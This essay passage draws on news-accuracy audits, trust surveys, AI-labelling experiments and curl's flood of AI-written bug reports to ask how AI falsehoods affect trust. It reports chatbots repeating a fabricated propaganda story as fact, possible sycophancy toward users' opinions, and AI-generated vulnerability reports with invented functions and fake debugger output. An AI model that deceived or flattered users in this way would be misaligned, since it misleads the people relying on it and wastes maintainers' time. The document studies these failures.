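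Two larger audits measured how often chatbots' answers about the news had problems. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The other audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to a companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU, this work took place in June and July 2025, so the results describe systems that are now well over a year old.

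| Questions | Published | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Elections | May 2026 | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| News | October 2025 | A major accuracy problem | 20% |
| News | October 2025 | A serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| News | October 2025 | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |

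The rate depends heavily on the definition. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* describes the 45% of answers with a significant problem as containing errors, but 25 of every 100 answers had a significant problem without a major accuracy error, and many of those had poor sourcing.

None of these rates is the honest share defined in the first section, because an answer usually contains several statements. Suppose each answer makes ten statements, and false ones are scattered at random. If 4.4% of the statements are false, the honest share is nearly 96%, but about 36% of the answers will contain at least one false statement. Someone who only wants the date of an election could reasonably rely on the chatbot without checking, but someone who copies the whole answer into a leaflet probably could not, because all ten statements would have to be true.

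The assistants in the broadcasters' audit also declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*. If they had declined 10% of questions, all of them ones they would otherwise have got badly wrong, the rate of major accuracy problems among the remaining answers would have dropped from 20% to 11%. If a chatbot declined to answer when it was unsure, the answers it did give would be more useful.

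### Looking for deception among the errors

Some falsehoods in chatbots' answers begin with people who want to deceive. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep (Euronews, 2025). The story came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio of his voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to a Russian propaganda network as their source.

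These answers arguably count as deceptive output because they were part of a systematic campaign and served a goal, though the goal was the propagandists'. The chatbots Full Fact tested a year later did better on sensitive questions, but the charity marked answers to only 22 questions and did not design the questions to repeat NewsGuard's test.

An audit could detect flattery by asking the same question while posing as users with different opinions. If the false answers changed to match the user's opinion, they would meet one of the tests of deception in the first section, since a system that has learned to please people gains more from a falsehood the user wants to hear. The broadcasters' toolkit lists sycophancy as a problem for evaluators to look for, under inappropriate sensitivity to wording. But a total such as 45% combines sycophancy with every other fault, so we can't tell from the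 audits what fraction of misleading answers are deceptive.

### More use, little confidence

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*) and found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them at least once a day. In August 2024, 33% had said they had ever used one. A change in the question's wording probably hides some of the growth. The 2024 figure would have included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, whereas the 2026 question asked whether people "ever use" one now.

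Two other questions had the same wording in both surveys. The share of adults who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose by a third, from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026. Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly did not visibly change. In both surveys, 59% had little or no confidence and only 8% had a lot.

The first of these trends is a little uncertain because it relies on people's impressions of how often they come across AI, and they may have become better at recognising it. In 2026, Pew also dropped a definition of AI from an earlier question, which could have changed what people had in mind. And trusting a company to act responsibly is different from believing its chatbot's answers.

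Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots' answers. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their confidence in AI companies. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence, yet the two groups were almost equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 49%). Both groups have access to the same products, so politics is a more plausible cause of the gap in confidence than the products' honesty.

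The strongest sign in this survey that falsehoods reduce reliance comes from the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots. When Gottfried and colleagues gave them five possible reasons, a majority said that possible inaccuracy played some part. But the most common major reason was a lack of interest, which 60% chose, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy.

Fewer than 60% of non-users called accuracy a major reason for not using chatbots, so fewer than about 31% of all adults can be avoiding them largely because of it. The share could be much lower, because people could choose several reasons, and someone with no interest in chatbots would avoid even one that made no mistakes. Some non-users may have tried a chatbot and caught its mistakes, while others may only have heard about them. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, so many of them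 are unlikely to learn that a system has improved.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, a share that is still growing. Trust in news overall had fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015. Some people who use chatbots for news may therefore be comparing them with news outlets they also distrust.

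### Developers who distrust their tools

Software developers can often check whether an AI tool was right by running the code it wrote, and they are among the heaviest users of AI tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks them about both trust and use in its annual survey. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives the earlier figures for use and general attitudes. LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) and ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* give the figures for trust.

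| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 43% | 33% | Answer options changed |
| Distrust the accuracy of their output | 31% | 46% | Answer options changed |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 percentage points and trust fell by 10. A neutral option added in 2025 probably doesn't explain the growth in distrust, although Stack Overflow cautions that it moved some answers. A neutral option should draw people away from both trust and distrust, but the combined share choosing one or the other rose from 74% to 79%.

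A rough calculation suggests that some existing users probably lost trust in AI between 2024 and 2025. Newcomers could also have lowered average trust, if the most sceptical developers were the last to adopt AI. If only users answered the trust question, about 27 of every 100 developers used AI and trusted its accuracy in 2024, and about 26 did in 2025. Newcomers could account for the entire fall in average trust only if none of the 17 in every 100 who had started using AI since 2024 trusted it.

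On the same assumption, the number who used AI and distrusted its accuracy nearly doubled, from 19 to 36 of every 100 developers. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that respondents choose to take part and are not a random sample. The mix of people answering could have changed between years.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2026 survey used a new question that let people describe when they trust AI.

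| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers that begin "I trust it". A developer who trusts AI only when they can check the output might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy, so they could be counted in the 87% without having changed their mind. Favourability barely moved, and it is easier to compare, although Stack Overflow slightly altered one of its answer labels. These figures are not good evidence that trust has either recovered or fallen further.

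The new question is still more informative than the old one. Only 6.6% of respondents trusted AI for important decisions, and only 12.3% distrusted it for most tasks. Most of the others found AI worth using under some conditions.

### How much checking people do

Developers report using AI in ways that are consistent with those conditions. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. When they develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they already know, and 61% use it to find faults. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on. They seem to rely on AI most where they could recognise a bad answer, and least where a mistake would do the most damage before anyone caught it.

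Some developers also check AI answers elsewhere. In the 2026 survey, 16% said they visited Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. In 2025, about three quarters said they would ask a colleague when they didn't trust an AI's answer, according to ITPro.

Members of the public seem to check less. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The true share could be lower if people overestimate how careful they are. Clicking is also an imperfect measure of checking, because a reader may open a link out of curiosity or check an answer with a separate search.

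If few people open the links, citations may reassure users without helping them, because unreliable answers can include citations too. About 93% of developers in the 2026 survey considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. But nearly a third of the answers in the broadcasters' 2025 audit had serious sourcing problems.

### Why people use what they distrust

Easy checking is the best-supported explanation among developers, almost half of whom named it as their condition for trust. Like the programmer in the first section, they can distrust a system and still gain by testing what it tells them. This explanation works less well for the public if three quarters of ChatGPT users don't even open the links.

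In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users also said that chatbots helped their productivity, and 9% said that chatbots hurt it. These are users' own impressions, and most people who found chatbots useless would no longer be users. But believing that chatbots help is enough to explain why people keep using them, whether or not the belief is correct.

Evidence is mixed on whether people use AI mainly when little is at stake. Developers tend to keep it away from live systems, and 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks. Yet 42% of chatbot users have asked one for medical advice. The survey didn't cover whether they followed the advice, took it to a doctor or were just curious about a minor symptom, so they may still have been cautious when the stakes were high.

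For some questions, the alternatives to a chatbot may be no better. The UK's AI Security Institute had people research political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Belief in true information rose and belief in false information fell by nearly identical amounts in both groups, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. Developers, however, often have colleagues they could ask, and they keep using AI anyway.

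People might also trust their own chatbot while distrusting AI in general. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%). Among those 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected harm. If a low opinion of AI kept people away from it, the younger group should use chatbots less than the older one, although the two groups differ in many other respects. A direct test would be to have people rate the accuracy of the chatbot they use and of AI in general, but the Pew questions about confidence concerned companies and the government.

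Finally, users may not notice the falsehoods, as in many of the last section's experiments. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, describes a test in which a consumer group's researchers asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The limit is £20,000, but the chatbot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have broken the tax rules. A saver who believed the limit was £25,000 would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

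The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, similarly warns that people follow bad advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or think the system knows better. Surveys can't measure how often this happens, because people can't report falsehoods they never noticed. Unnoticed errors could explain why many people keep using chatbots, but not why so many developers distrust tools they use every day, since those developers have presumably noticed plenty of mistakes.

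### Whether falsehoods are costing true statements their audience

These figures show that people have not abandoned AI in large numbers, even though chatbots often make mistakes and the press often reports them. Use could still have grown faster if the systems had been more honest, but nobody knows by how much.

Rising use of a chatbot can also hide a rise in the number of true answers people ignore. Suppose a person gets 100 true answers from a chatbot in one year, acts on 80 and ignores 20. The next year, after catching it in several falsehoods, they get 150 true answers and act on only 90. A survey would record more frequent use, and the person does act on more true answers than before, but they now ignore 60 instead of 20.

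It is equally hard to tell how much of the stated distrust comes from falsehoods. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the US in which people also distrust the technology executives who promote AI. A person could hold these views and still believe chatbots' answers are always accurate.

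Fear for jobs may also lower trust in AI, but Stack Overflow's figures for people learning to program are evidence against that explanation for this group. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI's output fell from 49% to 37%, while the share who worried about AI replacing jobs stayed at 15%. Their own experience of wrong answers is a more likely reason for the fall, though the survey's new neutral option may account for part of it. Most of those wrong answers were probably errors rather than deception, so even if they lowered trust, that would be weak evidence about deception.

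Some broadcasters go well beyond the evidence. EBU (2025) asserts that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the German broadcaster DW, DW's head predicts that people will eventually not know what to believe if 45% of AI answers have problems. The broadcasters' audit measured the quality of answers but did not test how readers respond to bad ones. Both organisations also compete with chatbots for public attention.

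In a survey accompanying the audit, 42% of adults said that errors in an AI answer would make them trust the original news outlet less, according to heise online. If people behave as they say, a chatbot that misreports a true story harms the outlet that reported it accurately.

### A study that could separate the causes

Records from a real service would be a better starting point than more opinion polls. The British government tested a chatbot for its website in two public pilots. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the researchers measured both accuracy and user trust. They could use records like these to compare how often people returned after a wrong first answer and after a right one.

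That comparison would still have problems. People with complicated tax affairs are more likely to get a wrong answer, and may also have different reasons for coming back. The average user asked fewer than three questions, which leaves little chance to discover that an answer was wrong. The wrong answers would also be errors rather than deception, unless something systematically caused the chatbot to mislead users.

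To isolate the effect of deception, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could give regular chatbot users a new assistant for several weeks, as Velez and colleagues did in their study of hidden persuasion. One group would get a truthful assistant. A second would get one that made harmless errors at a fixed rate, and a third would get one that told harmless falsehoods at the same rate, always in favour of a sponsor's products. Halfway through, the researchers would tell a random half of the second and third groups what their assistant had been doing.

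Everyone would then receive the same true answers to a new set of questions, with a small payment for good decisions. The researchers would record how often people acted on each answer, checked it first or ignored it. They would measure the effect of discovery by comparing people who had learned of the falsehoods with people who had not. They would also compare the second and third groups to see whether deception does more damage than error. If participants also had an assistant from another company, the study could measure any spillover to that assistant.

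Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose people normally act on 80% of true answers, and learning of the deception lowers this to 75%. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer people if each person made several decisions. A drop of five percentage points would be easy to miss in a survey of how often people use AI, but across millions of users it would mean that people ignored a great many more true answers.

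## News labelled as AI-made, and readers' turn to known outlets

Surveys can't count the true statements that people ignore, but an experiment can come closer by showing people the same true statement with and without a label attributing it to AI. In most such experiments with news, the label made people believe true reports slightly less. When a German newspaper reminded its readers how hard it is to spot AI-made images, they trusted the news a little less but were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

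### True headlines with an AI label

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, each participant in the US saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the true headlines and half of the false ones, and people had written the rest. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, on a 1-to-6 scale.

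Labelling all the AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and similar for human-written headlines that the researchers wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, a difference about six times as large as the AI label's effect. Labelling headlines as "false" had a much larger effect than the AI label, lowering ratings across accuracy and sharing by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66.

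The labelled headlines in this experiment were as likely to be true as the others, but participants couldn't know that. The second experiment, in the US and UK, tested what people thought the label meant. The label had no clear effect on participants who first read that it meant AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When participants were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell about as much as they did with no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who get no explanation assume that no human supervised the work.

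Other studies suggest that how much trust readers lose depends on what they think the AI did. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones. Toff and Simon (2023) found that readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-made, but the effect was much smaller when readers could see the AI's sources. However, *Unspectacular Feed*, a 2026 paper on crediting AI content, describes a study in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more but reduced their trust and subscriptions.

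These experiments measured the discount without first exposing anyone to AI deception, so they show how much suspicion people already had. Some of that suspicion may come from a dislike of automation.

### Where the discount is small or absent

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested AI labels on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at random by postal address. Such a panel should represent the public better than the volunteers in most such studies. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Labelling the article as generated by ChatGPT lowered its accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The label also reduced interest in learning about the policy, but it had little effect on support for the policy and did not increase worry about misinformation in general.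 Altay and Gilardi likewise found that labels did not reduce trust in news or journalists.

The label had a smaller effect on participants who had first read that AI was writing more and more news. They may have already suspected that the unlabelled article was written by AI, in which case the label would add less information.

In another experiment, labels made no clear difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the groups did not differ significantly in this gain or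 in how accurate they thought the argument was. The results are still compatible with the AI label reducing the gain in support by up to 1.7 points.

The word "expert" may have reassured people. Readers can also judge an argument partly by its reasoning, but they usually have to trust a headline's source. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical, factual writing may be credible whoever wrote it.

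Readers seem to find news slightly less credible when it is labelled as AI's work rather than a human's, according to an analysis by Kim, Lee and Park that combined 31 studies. The difference was larger when a human had actually written the article.

People may discount AI writing mainly when they think they have something better to turn to. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

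### What labels separate

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. AI labels lowered belief in political posts even when the posts' claims were true. When only some AI images had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested the same problem with 1,354 people in the US and EU, who judged claims in social media posts with AI-made or human-made images. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI-made images, but also led them to reject more true claims with AI-made images and accept more false claims with human-made ones. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

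Not every study finds these effects. Altay and Gilardi found no change in ratings of unlabelled headlines. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found that labels changed people's beliefs about who or what had made an image but not about whether it was truthful. It found only limited evidence that labelling some images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

If the effect is real, patchy labelling could benefit fakes that go unlabelled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive topics. When the researchers uploaded AI-made content with standard machine-readable markers of its origin, the platforms labelled 61% of it. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers of AI systems to add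 such markers, with four more months for systems already on the market, so labelling may improve.

Honest creators also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If honest creators disclose anyway and deceptive ones don't, labelled content will be more honest than other AI content, but people will still trust its creators less for disclosing.

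Even a perfect "AI-generated" label would only separate AI content from human content. In the first section's example, statements from both system A and system B would carry it, so the programmer couldn't tell them apart unless the label also named the system.

### Doubts about real photographs

AI can also make people doubt things that no AI produced. This doubt is closer to Fallis's concern about deepfakes than to reduced trust in AI statements, because the person is deciding whether a recording is genuine, not whether to believe an AI system.

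Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a close AI-made copy. When the real photograph had no credit, 47.2% thought it was AI-generated, about the same as the 45.8% who thought the unlabelled copy was. Crediting the photographer lowered the figure for the real photograph only to 42.9%.

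Neither the AI image nor its label clearly changed how many people signed up for the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. This doesn't prove that the belief put them off, because the researchers asked about the image after the sign-up decision, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to think its image was AI-generated.

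In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such doubts by raising them in randomly chosen readers. They worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper where one of the four researchers works. In early 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. In one, they saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which were AI-generated. In the other, they saw similar pictures and had to say where they were taken.

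Participants in the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. The quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered an overall measure of trust in news by 0.1. A July 2026 update by Campante and colleagues gives the results for each source, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Average trust after the other quiz | Difference after the AI quiz |
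|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| Public broadcasters (ARD and ZDF) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| Bild, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

The newspaper lost the least trust, but TikTok and the broadcasters lost only slightly more. As a share of the trust they started with, the tabloid and the social media platforms lost much more.

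The researchers also tracked about 6,000 of the participants' visits to the newspaper's pages. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5% more often than the comparison group. The difference faded over about three weeks. It came mainly from heavy readers, while light readers' visits did not change.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 3% of the AI quiz group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the other group, or roughly 37 fewer cancellations among 3,000 people. The true difference could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The gap kept widening after visits had returned to normal, perhaps because subscriptions came up for renewal at different times.

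Results were similar when the researchers compared the AI quiz group with subscribers who had taken neither quiz, so the other quiz probably didn't drive readers away. But the AI quiz came from the newspaper itself, which readers may then have seen as an ally against fakes. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern or trust. The experiment can't show whether doubt leads new readers to a reliable newspaper, because nearly all the participants already subscribed.

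### Why a reliable source can gain from distrust

Readers can trust a newspaper less and still have more reason to use it if its competitors have become worse. In Campante and colleagues' model, AI fakes make every outlet less accurate, but a trustworthy outlet can limit the damage to its own reports. If it limits the damage enough, demand for it rises even though trust in it falls.

Suppose a reader gains 10 by acting on a true report and loses 40 by acting on a false one, the same payoffs as the programmer's. A careful outlet whose reports are 98% true is worth 9 per report, and an ordinary one at 90% is worth 5. If fakes lower these shares to 96% and 80%, the careful outlet is worth 8 per report and the ordinary one nothing, so the gap between them doubles from 4 to 8. A reader who must pay 6 more per report for the careful outlet would now gain by switching to it.

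The careful outlet's lead stops growing once fewer than 80% of the ordinary outlet's reports are true, because the reader then ignores them all. After that, any further fakes that get past the careful outlet reduce its lead.

The careful outlet also has more reason to protect its reputation, because without it the outlet would now lose a lead of 8 instead of 4. When Campante and colleagues let outlets choose how much to spend on trustworthiness, more misinformation generally led them to spend more, and the better outlets spent the most. This depends on readers being able to recognise the outlet, since a bad collective reputation gives members of a group less reason to behave well.

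### When AI developers could gain too

An honest AI developer could gain in the same way if users knew which company's system they were using and had evidence that it was more reliable than others. That evidence could be a public record of the system's accuracy, or independent audits repeated after each update. Audits would matter most for answers that users can't check themselves. Deception by other systems would then give users a reason to switch to the honest one, and give its developer a reason to keep it honest.

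But readers could turn to the newspaper as an alternative to AI, an advantage no AI developer has. One of its slogans was "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." People who lose trust in chatbots may turn to a newspaper or a doctor instead of a more honest chatbot, especially if they think all AI systems are alike.

A good name also stops being an advantage when users don't know which system they are using. Suppose a shop's help assistant runs on a model that the shop doesn't name. Customers who get good answers can't credit the model's developer, and those who catch a falsehood may blame the shop or AI in general. The shop knows which model it bought and could still reward an honest developer, but only as far as honesty benefits the shop. If customers rarely discover falsehoods, the shop might prefer a less honest model that sells more.

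A well-known name can also attract copies. The more people trust a chatbot, the more a fraudulent app can gain by using its name and logo. If users can't tell the two apart, the copy's falsehoods will make them trust the original less. The developer could limit the damage by giving users an easy way to confirm that an app is genuine.

A user who knows which chatbot they are using may still paste its answer into an email or web page without saying where it came from. Readers then can't take the chatbot's track record into account. Machine-readable markers could keep images and video linked to the system that made them, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that social media platforms commonly strip these markers after upload.

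## Where claims can be checked: curl's security reports and AI-written mathematics

A reader who can't tell which system produced a statement may still be able to test the statement itself. Programmers can try to reproduce a reported flaw in their software, and mathematicians can run a proof through a program that verifies every step. AI systems now write many security reports and proofs, some of them wrong. People in both fields still use these reports and proofs, but checking them has nearly overwhelmed some programmers.

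### Invented flaws in curl

curl is free software that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who founded it and still leads its development, estimates in *The pressure* that phones, cars, televisions and other devices hold perhaps 30 billion copies. A *vulnerability*, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, might therefore affect a large part of the world's population.

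In 2019 curl started a *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. It paid from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 the scheme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

The curl team used to confirm more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, but in the first half of 2025 it confirmed only about 5%. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", meaning that people had generated them with a chatbot and sent them in unchecked. Those reports can't explain the whole fall, because without them the confirmed share would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg had also noticed more bad reports that seemed to come from people, though he often suspected AI had written those too.

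A May 2025 report described an attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg spent far too long on the report before finding that the supposedly faulty function did not exist and that the debugger output was fake.

Reports like this arguably count as deceptive output, because a more alarming report could earn a larger payment. Stenberg thinks senders labelled every report critical because of the top prize. But he believes many senders thought they were helping, so some of the false reports were probably mistakes rather than deception.

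### Remedies that failed

Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. The question mainly penalised honest senders, because admitting AI use invited suspicion and false denials were hard to disprove.

Banning people did little, since they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered a sender's reputation score after a rejected report, but newcomers could escape this in the same way. Ground squirrels, by contrast, can learn to ignore an unreliable caller because the caller can't change its identity.

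curl also threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public", a warning quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026). Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg considered charging a fee that senders of good reports would get back. This would have made false reports expensive and true ones free, but he thought it too hostile for an open project, and curl had no system for handling the money.

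At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports. Skilled researchers who had sent good reports lost their payments too, because of the reports other people had sent.

### More reports, and better ones

curl had moved its reports to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Almost all of them involved AI. Yet the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them, as Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). A rule of rejecting anything written with AI might have looked sensible in mid-2025, but by then it would have discarded nearly every true report.

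In May, curl received an audit by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The audit listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that he and his colleagues examined them for several hours and agreed with one, which was minor. Three concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The audit also described about 20 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms. Mythos was much better at recognising a fault than at judging whether it was dangerous.

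SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, including one that was 25 years old. By then the team was exhausted, and throughout July it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly curl's best decision in a long while. He knew of no emergency during the break, but said it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained from it.

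Some people urged him to go further and ignore AI-written reports permanently. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he replied in October that the reports were typically accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. Invented reports had been practically gone since spring, but many users believed curl was still receiving them. Stenberg knew otherwise because his team checked the reports, while people who had only heard about the problem had no such reason to change their minds.

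He also had a recent example of what curl could lose. That month curl fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg (2026) credits the discovery to Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws. The report included everything needed to reproduce the problem, and curl released its next version a few weeks early to fix it.

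On 5 November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because of October's discovery and applied its fixes without checking them would have made curl less safe.

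The honest share of this batch depends on which claim one counts. Only 11% of the reports correctly identified a vulnerability, but 91% correctly identified something that needed fixing. The 11% figure would probably have been higher a year earlier, because curl had since begun to reject vulnerabilities that were very unlikely to harm anyone. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high-quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

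### What it is worth to read a report

Let c be the time it takes to assess a report, and let V be the value of a true one, measured in hours of the team's time and after subtracting the work of fixing the flaw. Reading reports pays only if

p × V > c.

In 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece. If a report takes four person-hours in total, the team would spend 25 hours on assessment for each real vulnerability when 16% of reports are real, and 80 hours when 5% are. In early 2026 Stenberg put the share at one in 20 or 30, and at one in 30 the team would spend 120 hours.

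Even 120 hours is little compared with the harm that a serious flaw could do across billions of devices. A vulnerability report is a warning, so high stakes lower the break-even share, as they do for a predator deciding whether to avoid a coral snake. This may be why curl's security team kept reading when only one report in 20 described a vulnerability. But most of the benefit goes to curl's users, so reading a report can be well worth the time overall without being worth it for the person who has to read it. The team has seven members, some of whom may have only three hours a week for curl.

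True reports also take time, because someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Convincing reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The table compares ten weeks in mid-2025 with ten weeks in spring 2026. The numbers of reports and vulnerabilities are calculated from the rates Stenberg gave, and the hours are assumptions.

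| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 70 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1 | 11 |
| Hours to assess each report | 4 | 6 |
| Further hours for each real vulnerability | 10 | 10 |
| Total hours | 90 | 530 |
| Hours per real vulnerability | 90 | 48 |

On these assumptions, the team got nearly twice as much from each hour in 2026 as in 2025, but it needed almost six times as many hours. A team with 300 hours available could have handled all the work in 2025, but in 2026 it would have had to leave more than two fifths undone, however much it trusted the reports.

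So true statements can go unread even when no one doubts them. The July pause is the clearest case of curl turning away true reports, and it came when the reports were better than ever. Deception makes such overload worse because each false report takes time needed for a true one, but an honest source can cause it alone by sending too many reports.

AI has made reports much cheaper to produce than to check. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000 in wages, or about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to generate each one.

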